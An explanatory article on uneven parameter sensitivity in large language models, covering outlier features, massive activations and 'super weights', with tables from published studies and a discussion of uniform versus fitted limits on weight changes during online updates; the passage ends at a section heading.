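# Outlier weights and uneven parameter sensitivity in large language models

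## What does it mean for one weight to matter more than another?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. A model usually has billions of them, nearly all entries in large matrices, and removing any single one normally changes nothing that a user would notice. Some models have exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one particular weight in Llama-7B to zero destroys the model's ability to write text, while removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than that one, lowers its accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

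These findings are relevant to models that keep learning after release. The simplest safety rule for such a model is to set the same limit on how far every weight can move. Whether that is sensible depends on how much the weights differ in importance, and this difference can change depending on whether weights are deleted or only adjusted slightly. Most of the striking results come from deleting weights, but the rule concerns small changes, and a model may still tolerate a small change well in a weight it cannot do without.

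### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that has stayed much the same across developers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Meta's Llama models, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers typically a few thousand long, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the last layer outputs the original vector plus everything the blocks added. This running sum is called the residual stream. A very large number that an early block adds to one coordinate therefore stays there until a later block adds the negative of that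 number.

Each block begins with a normalization step, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates. This gives every vector the same length while preserving the ratios between its coordinates. One very large coordinate therefore shrinks all the others in the normalized vector that the rest of the block receives.

The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it blends vectors computed from that token and the ones before it, with larger shares for those that match better. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection, each expand the normalized vector to about three or four times its length. The block passes the gate projection's output through a smooth nonlinear function, then multiplies the result entry by entry with the up projection's output.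 A last matrix, the down projection, brings the product back to the original width, and the block adds the result to the residual stream. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran many of the experiments in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* on OLMo-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. The down projection in each layer has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, or almost 17 million weights.

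A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, so they depend on the input, while the weights stay the same. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Training adjusts the weights to lower it. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens. Yu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.67 for the intact Llama-7B on a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

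### From one weight to one output

Write x for the vector that enters a matrix W and y for the vector that comes out. Each output is a sum of products:

y_j = Σ_k W_jk x_k

The weight W_jk multiplies input x_k and contributes to output y_j. If the weight changes by ε and everything else stays fixed, y_j changes by exactly ε·x_k, and the matrix's other outputs don't change. For a given ε, this effect does not depend on the weight's size. Deleting the weight is the special case ε = −W_jk, which changes y_j by −W_jk·x_k, so size does matter. In both cases, the effect also depends on the activation x_k, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

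A small weight on a large input can contribute more to a model's output than a large weight on a small one. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this to pruning, which shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. Earlier pruning usually removed the smallest weights. The paper's method instead scores each weight by its absolute size times the magnitude of its input over some sample text. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B by size alone cut its mean accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0 to 46.9 percent, while removing half by the combined score cut it only to 54.2 percent.

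By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W_jk is (∂L/∂y_j)·x_k, and the second derivative, or curvature, is (∂²L/∂y_j²)·x_k². All the weights in row j share the first factor in each expression, so, as Subramanian and colleagues derive, a weight whose input is M times the typical one has M times the gradient and M² times the curvature of its neighbors in the row. An input 100 times larger than usual gives 10,000 times the curvature. The comparison holds only within a row, because different outputs can affect the loss to very different degrees.

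### Four measures of importance

If a weight w changes by a small amount Δ, the loss changes by approximately gΔ + ½hΔ², where g is the gradient and h is the curvature. Three of the four commonly used measures of a weight's importance follow directly from this expression.

The damage from deletion is the rise in loss, or in perplexity, after setting w to zero. It needs no approximation, but measuring it for every weight would mean running the model billions of times. The gradient g is the change in loss per unit change in w, for very small changes. The curvature h, the second derivative, is the rate at which the gradient changes as w changes, and it determines how much a small step changes the loss where the gradient is close to zero. Relative sensitivity, the product w·g, measures the effect of a percentage change in w. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes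 in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) proves that multiplying w by 1 + δ changes the loss by δ·w·g, to first order.

We can compare these measures with a small example, the output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first weight is 2 and its input is 1, while the second weight is 0.1 and its input is 10, so the output is 3. If the correct output is 2.9 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss starts at 0.005.

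| Measure | Weight of 2, input of 1 | Weight of 0.1, input of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss after deletion | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 1 |
| Curvature | 1 | 100 |
| Relative sensitivity | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rise in loss when the weight grows by 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.6 |

The large weight matters more by deletion or relative sensitivity, but the small one matters far more by gradient or curvature. The last row is the relevant one when there is a fixed limit on how far weights can move. A step of 0.1 in the small weight has forty times the effect of the same step in the large one, because it doubles the small weight but adds only 5 percent to the large one.

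Gradient and curvature agree in this example, but they can also disagree. If the correct output were 3, the error would be zero, and so would both gradients and both relative sensitivities. The curvatures would still be 1 and 100, and deleting the first weight would still raise the loss by 2, and deleting the second by 0.5. Training pushes a model's gradients towards zero, on average over its training data, so a gradient near zero is poor evidence that a weight is safe to change.

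Curvature has been used for this purpose since 1990, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* set out to replace the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency". They defined saliency as the change in the training objective after deleting a parameter, and estimated it as ½hw². For the two weights above, with the correct output at 3, the formula gives 2 and 0.5, which are exact because the toy loss is quadratic. For a real network, the formula relies on three assumptions: training has reached a minimum, so the gradient term drops out; the effects of several deletions add up; and the loss stays close to quadratic as a parameter is reduced to zero. On a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten postal codes, deleting parameters in order of estimated saliency did much less harm than deleting the smallest first. The predictions held for roughly the first 800 deletions,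 then failed because of interactions between parameters and higher-order terms. Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) included the interactions and reported that both magnitude and the 1990 method often pick the wrong weights.

The damage from deleting a weight, ½hw², depends on both its curvature and its size, so we cannot infer the weight's sensitivity from that damage alone. Deleting a weight of 2 with a curvature of 1 causes a damage of 2, as does deleting a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 400. But moving the second weight by 0.01 causes 400 times as much damage as moving the first by the same amount.

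Experiments by Datta and colleagues show that the measures also disagree in real language models. In LLaMA3.2-3B, masking about 1,500 weights with extreme values of w·g, half a millionth of the model, brought scores close to zero on most of their tests. With 8,000 such weights masked, Qwen3-4B answered a simple arithmetic problem by repeatedly writing a name from the question. Masking the same number of weights picked by gradient alone, or by size alone, left its answer correct. However, masking changes a weight by 100 percent, far outside the range in which the first-order theorem is reliable. The experiments show that w·g is good at finding weights whose removal is harmful, but they do not measure the effect of changing those weights by one percent.

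### Limits on how far a weight may move

An online update changes a model's weights after release, using new data. Anyone who has to vouch for the model, such as a developer's safety team, an auditor or a hospital that uses it, then has test results only for the old weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, observe that repeating the full evaluation after every update is often impractical because it takes too much computing or time, or requires data that are no longer available. They instead choose in advance a region of weight values throughout which the model provably meets a stated requirement. Any update that stays inside the region meets that requirement, whatever data or learning algorithm produced it.

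The simplest region of this sort is a uniform limit, which requires every weight to stay within the same distance ε of its original value: |W′_jk − W_jk| ≤ ε for all j and k. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses exactly this set, one layer at a time, to derive an upper bound on how far a network's outputs can shift. An overseer could write the limit into a contract or regulation as a single number. An auditor could then check it by subtracting the old weights from the new and finding the largest absolute difference, without seeing the new training data or trusting whoever ran the training. Choosing an ε that keeps the model safe still requires some knowledge of the activations, because the effect of changing a weight by ε is ε·x_k, which depends on the activation x_k.

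A relative limit allows each weight to move by at most a fixed percentage of its own size. The case for it is that very different weights can compute the same thing. In a Llama-style feed-forward block, multiplying a row of the up projection by ten and dividing the matching column of the down projection by ten leaves every output unchanged, but the weights in that column become ten times as sensitive to a step of fixed size. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proved for simpler networks that rescaling can change gradient and curvature without changing the network's behavior. Such rescaling does not change relative sensitivity or the damage from deleting a weight.

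*ASAM* (2021), which describes a training method that seeks weights whose neighbors also have low loss, gives a toy example with two positive weights and a loss of |w₁w₂ − 0.04|. The pairs (0.2, 0.2) and (2, 0.02) both give zero loss. Adding 0.01 to every weight raises the loss to 0.0041 for the first pair and 0.0203 for the second, while raising every weight by 5 percent gives a loss of 0.0041 for both. The method therefore limits the change divided by the weight, which, as *SAMSON* (2022) explains, lets large weights change more than small ones. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) still lists the use of a single radius for all parameters as a defect of the original technique. These papers aim to improve training and make no claim about safe updates. As a safety measure, the relative limit has the drawback that it allows the largest weights to change most, whatever they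 do, and does not allow a weight of zero to change.

A fitted limit gives each weight its own permitted range, narrow where the model is sensitive and wide where it is not. Together these ranges form a box, which is one of the kinds of region that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute. The drawback is that every weight needs its own range to be calculated and stored, and the calculation depends on data from the task whose performance is to be preserved.

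In the two-weight example, a uniform limit of ε = 0.1 lets the first weight shift the output by 0.1 and the second shift it by 1. Keeping the second weight's shift to 0.1 requires cutting ε to 0.01, which restricts the first weight to a tenth of the movement it could safely make. A language model has billions of weights, and in Llama-7B, deleting some does vastly more damage than deleting others. If weights differ nearly as much in their sensitivity to small steps, a single ε tight enough for the most sensitive ones may leave the others too little room to learn.

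## What are outlier features, and what happens when they are removed?

By 2021, several studies had shown that researchers could prune BERT, an early language model from Google, quite heavily with little loss of quality. But in *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found a few dozen weights whose removal severely degrades the model.

BERT fills in words hidden in the middle of a text instead of predicting the next one. It also normalizes at the end of each layer, and this step has two learned weights for every coordinate j, a scaling factor γ_j and a bias β_j:

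y_j = γ_j·x̂_j + β_j

Here x̂_j is the normalized value. Setting both weights to zero makes y_j zero for every input token, which removes a whole coordinate from the layer's output.

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both weights lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, had two such coordinates, 308 and 381. Zeroing their weights in every layer, 48 of the model's 110 million, raised the loss on Wikipedia text from 2.30 to 4.53, or the perplexity from about 10 to 93. Zeroing 48 such weights at randomly chosen coordinates gave an average loss of 2.31 over 1,000 draws. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, zeroing the outlier weights raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

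The size of these weights explains only part of the effect. Zeroing the 24 largest scaling factors in BERT-base, wherever they were in the network, along with their biases, gave a loss of only 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest biases instead gave a loss of 3.42. Deleting the two outlier coordinates in only the first or only the last layer did little harm, and the damage grew as they were deleted from more layers. BERT seems to depend on the same coordinates standing out throughout the network.

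Removing these coordinates also hurt versions of BERT-base that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on particular tasks. The score on a test of sentence similarity fell by 44 points from 88.8, and accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell by 28 points from 84.1 percent. Deleting random pairs of coordinates changed no score by much more than a point. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs and found that average MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5 to 58.4 percent.

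However, when Kovaleva and colleagues deleted both coordinates before fine-tuning, the resulting models scored at most 2.9 points below normal. BERT can learn these tasks without the two coordinates if its other weights can adjust, so the large losses from deleting them after fine-tuning show only how heavily a finished model relies on them.

The effect was weakest in GPT-2, the only model in the study that processes text only from left to right, as most current chatbots do. Deleting GPT-2's most important coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2.

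### Outlier features become systematic in larger models

Larger left-to-right models depend on such coordinates much more. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (*LLM.int8()*, 2022) found them while trying to store models in 8-bit numbers, which halves the memory needed. Existing methods worked reasonably well on small models but broke down on larger ones because a handful of coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than the rest.

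The paper counts a coordinate as an outlier feature if its values reach a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6 percent of the tokens. Other coordinates usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. In a series of models from Meta, outlier features became more numerous with size, and eventually reached every layer:

| Parameters | Outlier features | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median magnitude of the most common one |
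|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| 1.3 billion | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden spread of outliers between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. But their 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, came from a different developer than the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the two differ in more than size. When they ordered their models by perplexity instead of parameter count, the spread looked gradual. They conclude that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, which depends only partly on its size.

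While processing 2,048 tokens, the 6.7-billion-parameter model produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Setting the outlier features to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, which would take a model from 13 to somewhere between 90 and 145. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1 percent. In a separate test, the researchers zeroed the outlier features at the input of one attention block at a time. On average, the largest share of a token's attention going to any one other token fell from about 40 percent to about 20 percent, so the features evidently help concentrate attention on particular tokens.

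The paper's remedy was to keep the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and store the rest in 8. Its explanation was that "even tiny errors" in these features do great harm. The zeroing experiment cannot establish this, because replacing a value of 40 with 0 is a large error.

### Massive activations are single values

An outlier feature takes large values on many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes individual activations that are rarer and much more extreme. It roughly defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, its residual stream at a middle layer contains about 40,000 numbers with a median magnitude of about 0.2, and at most four of them are massive. In one measurement, the massive ones had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and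 477, while the next largest was 157. In LLaMA2-70B, some massive activations exceed 15,000.

Massive activations also occur in predictable places. In LLaMA2-7B they always lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, whatever that token is. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". The researchers suggest that these tokens are convenient places to store a number unrelated to the text, because every later token can draw on the first one and a period carries little meaning that could be lost. The values appear abruptly in an early layer and stay nearly unchanged until the last few layers.

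The activations at one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier feature is a column with many large entries, whereas a massive activation is a single enormous entry. Using the 2022 definition of outlier features, Sun and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in a coordinate that had massive activations.

### Zero against the mean

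Sun and colleagues tested what massive activations do by overwriting them with a fixed value at the layer where they first appear, then letting the computation continue. Setting the massive activations to zero raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity became too large for the computer to represent, and its mean accuracy on five tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

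They then replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts. Perplexity stayed at 4.88 for the larger model and 5.47 for the smaller one, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 percentage points.

This second result is why massive activations are called biases. In a layer that computes Wx + b, the bias b is a learned constant that doesn't depend on the input x. Activations usually do vary with the input, and later layers can use that variation. Replacing a massive activation with its mean removes the variation but keeps the average level, while replacing it with zero removes both. Only the replacement with zero does damage, so later layers depend on the level but make no noticeable use of the variation.

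The largest activations vary little from text to text. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 percent of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was 1.1 percent of the mean. Setting these activations to zero therefore moves them by about 18 standard deviations in the first model and 88 in the second, far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Setting them to their mean typically moves them by a few percent or less, which is harmless. This is early evidence that a model can tolerate small changes to activations it cannot do without, although it does not cover weights or changes larger than those that occur naturally.

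A massive activation at one token can act as a bias for all the others because of normalization and attention. Massive activations account for nearly all of the length of their token's vector, so after normalization the vector is almost the same whatever the word was. Later tokens then direct most of their attention to that token, and attention adds nearly the same vector to each of them. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B these added vectors were almost identical across tokens and very similar across texts. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by a different group, calls massive activations "implicit parameters" for this reason.

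The comparison with a bias is not exact. A true bias does not depend on position, but massive activations can occur at the first period, whose position varies with the text. Replacing the activations with their mean does not change where they occur. Their values also depend on position. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had to compute separate means for first tokens and later tokens because the two differ so much in scale.

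### Large does not always mean important

Owen and colleagues repeated both tests on a much wider range of models. The mean was almost always harmless, but the effect of zero varied enormously. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
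| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

In the last three models, removing activations a thousand times larger than typical ones does little harm. Models of the same family can differ too. Zeroing these activations raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B from 6.88 to 172, but barely affected the 12-billion-parameter version. Owen and colleagues looked for a way to tell which models would be harmed and found only a weak pattern with exceptions, so finding out whether a particular model depends on its massive activations requires testing that model.

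The measured effect of removal also depends on the test. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that replace most of their attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. Massive activations in these models peak just before each remaining full attention layer. At each of those points, the researchers zeroed the four largest values at the first token. Average accuracy across six models and ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. Accuracy on questions about everyday physics fell only from 70.1 to 66.8 percent, but on the hardest test of finding a planted item in a long text it fell from 36.9 to 4.3 percent. In two of the models, the researchers also tried zeroing four random values instead, and performance stayed near normal.

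Zeroing a massive activation makes its token's vector much shorter, so the next normalization step enlarges all the other coordinates. This rescaling, rather than the missing value itself, might cause the damage. In the same study, Su and colleagues tested this by making normalization divide by the vector's original length even after the deletion. Substantial losses remained, so rescaling cannot be the whole explanation, at least in these hybrid models.

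Outlier features, unlike massive activations, may carry information about the text. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they found 4 to 38 coordinates that are extreme for most inputs, most of which are not outliers in earlier layers. Zeroing the outlier coordinates reduced the accuracy of next-word prediction by about 5 to 19 percentage points in six models, for example from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in Qwen-14B. The reduction was less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing random coordinates never reduced accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

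In most of these models, the outlier coordinates push predictions towards common words such as "the" and "in", which are reasonable guesses when the context gives little information. Without these coordinates, the models predict rare words more often. Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often after its outliers were removed. Macocco and colleagues think the difference may come from the type of model or from how each study defined an outlier. Outlier features may not all serve the same function.

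### One channel in LLaDA-8B

The most extreme dependence on a single coordinate so far comes from a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills it in over several passes. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compares one such model, LLaDA-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture but writes one token at a time from left to right.

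In LLaDA-8B, coordinate 3848 (the paper calls coordinates channels) has the largest values through roughly the first half of the layers, up to five times those of the next largest coordinate. It is large at every token position, unlike a massive activation. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy from 83 percent to zero on a small subset of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When asked what a set of glasses would cost, the model repeated the word "buy". Removing the strongest coordinate from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy only from 83 to 79 percent.

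Llama may still depend on its outliers, even though removing one coordinate causes only a small loss. Its strongest coordinate changes from layer to layer, so removing one leaves others in place. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations in the related LLaMA-3.2 models ruined their performance. Llama's outliers are less concentrated than those of a model that relies on one coordinate throughout many layers.

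Conzelmann and colleagues liken LLaDA's outlier to a constant bias. Removing the outlier shows that the model needs it, but doesn't show that its value could be held constant. They also trained two small models that differed only in whether they learned by diffusion or from left to right. This comparison provides no evidence about what causes the outlier, because the diffusion model, which had 160 million parameters, did not develop one. They had not expected an outlier in such a small model.

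Although LLaDA-8B failed completely without one coordinate and Llama-3.1-8B lost little performance without its own, LLaDA-8B withstood small changes throughout its weights far better. Rounding the weights to 3 bits lowered its GSM8K performance by only 1.8 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The rounding method, GPTQ, tries to keep each layer's output close to the original, so this was not a test of arbitrary changes.

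## How can removing one weight collapse a language model?

Sun and colleagues showed that some models cannot do without their massive activations. Yu and colleagues, who were looking for better ways to compress models, found a source for them. In Llama-7B they traced the massive activation to a single weight, in row 3968 and column 7003 of the down projection in layer 2, and named it the super weight. (Their layer numbers start at zero, so layer 2 is the third of 32.)

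The researchers set the super weight to zero and tested the model on seven sets of questions and two bodies of text. In a separate run, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest of the other weights.

| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |

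A mean accuracy of 35 percent is not much better than guessing. Six of the seven tests are multiple-choice, and random answers would give a mean of about 29 percent. In the seventh, LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage without a list of options, and accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent. Given the opening "My favorite condiment is", the intact model continued with mustard, while the damaged one produced a string of unrelated symbols.

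The super weight stands out from the other 7,000 weights because its input is enormous. Its size alone cannot explain the damage from removing it, since some of those weights are larger.

### How the massive activation arises

The input to the down projection comes from multiplying the outputs of the gate and up projections, so two moderately large numbers can produce a very large one. If both outputs have a 20 in the same position, the product there is 400. In Llama-7B, the largest input to the down projection stands out only in layer 2, where position 7003 has a magnitude in the hundreds. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, had already reported such spikes in several model families, mainly in early and late layers and at only a couple of tokens in a text.

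The super weight then amplifies this input. Coordinate 3968 of the block's output is a sum of thousands of products, but one of them dominates:

y_3968 ≈ W_3968,7003 · x_7003

The result is a massive activation on the order of a thousand, which the block adds to the residual stream.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same chain in Llama-2-7B while studying why later tokens direct so much attention to the first one. In layer 1, neuron 7890, a position in the vector between the up and down projections, has exceptionally large weights in both the gate and the up projection. The first token's normalized vector points in a similar direction to the neuron's gate weights, so the gate's output is large, and the up projection's output is very large too. For later tokens, the match is poor or the up projection's output is negligible, so the product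 of the two outputs stays small. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. The first token can attend only to itself, whereas each later token receives a blend of several vectors, which averages out extreme values.

Most of the weights that carry neuron 7890's value through the down projection are close to zero, but a few are large, so nearly all of the signal ends up in a few coordinates. One of these is 2533, which has massive activations in this model. Yu and colleagues had listed the super weight of Llama-2-7B at row 2533, column 7890 of the same layer.

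If this account is right, deleting the weights that produce the large input should do similar damage to deleting the one that amplifies it. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, tested this in an early layer of Llama-3-8B. They zeroed the rows of the gate and up projections that compute the five largest inputs to the down projection. These rows contain about 41,000 weights, or 0.0005 percent of the model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.75 to 105. When they instead kept those rows and zeroed the rest of the two matrices, perplexity rose only to 10. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the first deletion raised perplexity from 2.7 to 11,136, and the second raised it only to 3.5.

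The massive activation then stays almost unchanged in the residual stream, because skip connections carry it past each block and most later blocks add very little to that coordinate. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight, the activation shrank by 75 percent throughout the later layers, which confirms that the weight causes most of it.

### Common words take over

Deleting the super weight also changes which words the model predicts. Yu and colleagues averaged Llama-7B's predictions over 500 LAMBADA passages. Without the super weight, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a period rose about fivefold, and that of a comma about tenfold. Words with more specific meanings became two to three times less likely. OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B changed in the same way.

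For example, given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. With the weight removed, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent.

Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, the very common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. The results also fit a more general explanation. A model that can no longer use the context must rely mostly on how common each word is, so it will favor "the" and the comma whatever caused the failure. The 9 percent supports this explanation, because a model with a strong new preference for stopwords would give its top word a higher probability. Lowering the stopwords' scores by hand in the damaged model could help separate the two explanations. If suppressing stopwords is the super weight's main function, "cold" should become the top prediction again.

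### Finding super weights with one prompt

Using the spikes to find super weights takes much less computation than deleting weights one by one. Yu and colleagues run the model once on a single prompt and record the largest input and the largest output of each layer's down projection. If both are extreme in the same layer, the input's position gives the super weight's column and the output's position gives its row. They then set that weight to zero and run the model again. Any remaining pair of spikes reveals another super weight, and the search ends when the largest activations are much smaller.

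Subramanian and colleagues found that the spikes in OLMo-1B hardly depend on the text. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the same nine weight positions always produced the largest spikes, while the next most consistent position did so in only 63 percent of passages. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a reliable spike may not be enough to make a weight critical.

Their directory covers nine models:

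| Model | Super weights | Layers | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 3968 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 3, 10 | 5633 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 4743 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 2070 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1764 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 269 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2, 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 |

Within each model except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights have the same row number, so they write to the same coordinate of the residual stream. In Phi-3-mini, one neuron in each of two layers writes to the same three coordinates. Most super weights are in the first few layers, but OLMo-7B has one in layer 24, which does not fit the paper's statement that they always occur early.

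The rows for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B match coordinates where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. However, both Llama-2 models have a second such coordinate (1415 in the 7B model and 2100 in the 13B model) for which the directory lists no super weight. Some massive activations may therefore come from many weights acting together.

Yu and colleagues also examined versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The super weights were in the same positions as in the original models, although their values may have changed. At least this kind of training does not seem to make a different weight critical.

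### Putting the activation back

If the super weight matters only because it creates the massive activation, restoring that activation should repair the model. Yu and colleagues deleted the weight, then put the massive activation back at the layer where it first appears. These are the accuracies in percent, with the recovered share of the loss calculated from them:

| Test | Intact | Weight deleted | Activation restored | Share of loss recovered |
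|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 41.81 | 19.80 | 26.60 | 31% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 75.29 | 39.60 | 54.63 | 42% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.93 | 100% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.51 | 0.52 | 12.79 | 17% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.67 | 59.90 | 67.95 | 43% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.60 | 39.40 | 61.70 | 40% |
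| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 70.01 | 56.12 | 70.01 | 100% |
| Mean | 70.11 | 35.14 | 50.09 | 43% |

Yu and colleagues report that restoring the massive activation recovered about 42 percent of the accuracy lost by removing the super weight, and conclude that the activation is only part of how the super weight works.

The 42 percent recovery may be too high, and the published numbers are not enough to settle whether it is. The restored scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande match the intact model's to the second decimal place, while the model recovers less than half of its loss on every other test. Someone may have copied these two scores from the wrong row. Without them, the recovery is about 31 percent. The paper's text also gives the restored mean as 49.94 rather than 50.09, a gap too large for rounding. If 49.94 and the other five scores are correct, the two doubtful scores together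 are only about one point below the intact model's, and the 42 percent holds.

Perplexity recovered much less than accuracy. On Wikipedia text it fell from 1,211 to 721, still far above the original 5.67. Deletion raised the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by 5.36, and restoration removed 0.52 of that, or about 10 percent. Restoration removed the same share on web text. Multiple-choice tests only require the model to rank a few given answers, so scores can improve while the model remains almost useless for writing.

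The super weight affects only one coordinate, 3968, of the down projection's output for each token. Restoring this coordinate exactly at every token would make all later computation identical to the intact model's. The remaining damage must therefore come from tokens where the experiment did not restore the coordinate, unless the restored value was inaccurate.

The other affected tokens could be ordinary ones that each lose a small contribution, or a few that each lose a large one. If Llama-7B, like Llama-2-7B, also has a massive activation at the first period or line break, restoring only the first token's value would not repair it. Li and colleagues found that most tokens hardly activate the relevant neuron in Llama-2-7B, which also favors the second explanation. A direct test would restore the coordinate at one group of tokens at a time.

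The effect on attention is also unclear. An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, and massive activations usually occur at such tokens. Yu and colleagues expected removing the super weight to eliminate the sinks, but they persisted even though the model had collapsed. By contrast, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that no sinks formed at any depth in Llama-3-8B after a stronger intervention, which removed everything that the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token.

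The two results may be compatible. Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B leaves about a quarter of the massive activation, which is still far larger than ordinary activations and may be enough to hold attention on the token. In that case, the loss of attention sinks cannot fully explain the collapse. The weaker activation might still attract attention but change what later layers receive from it. Apple, where most of the paper's authors worked, listed the precise mechanism as a question for future research in its 2025 summary of the findings.

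That summary also describes super weights as parameters that, "if altered", can destroy a model's ability to write. The collapse experiments show this only for deletion. When Yu and colleagues instead made the weight in Llama-7B somewhat larger, mean accuracy rose slightly, to 70.51 percent.

### Repairing the model without replacing the weight

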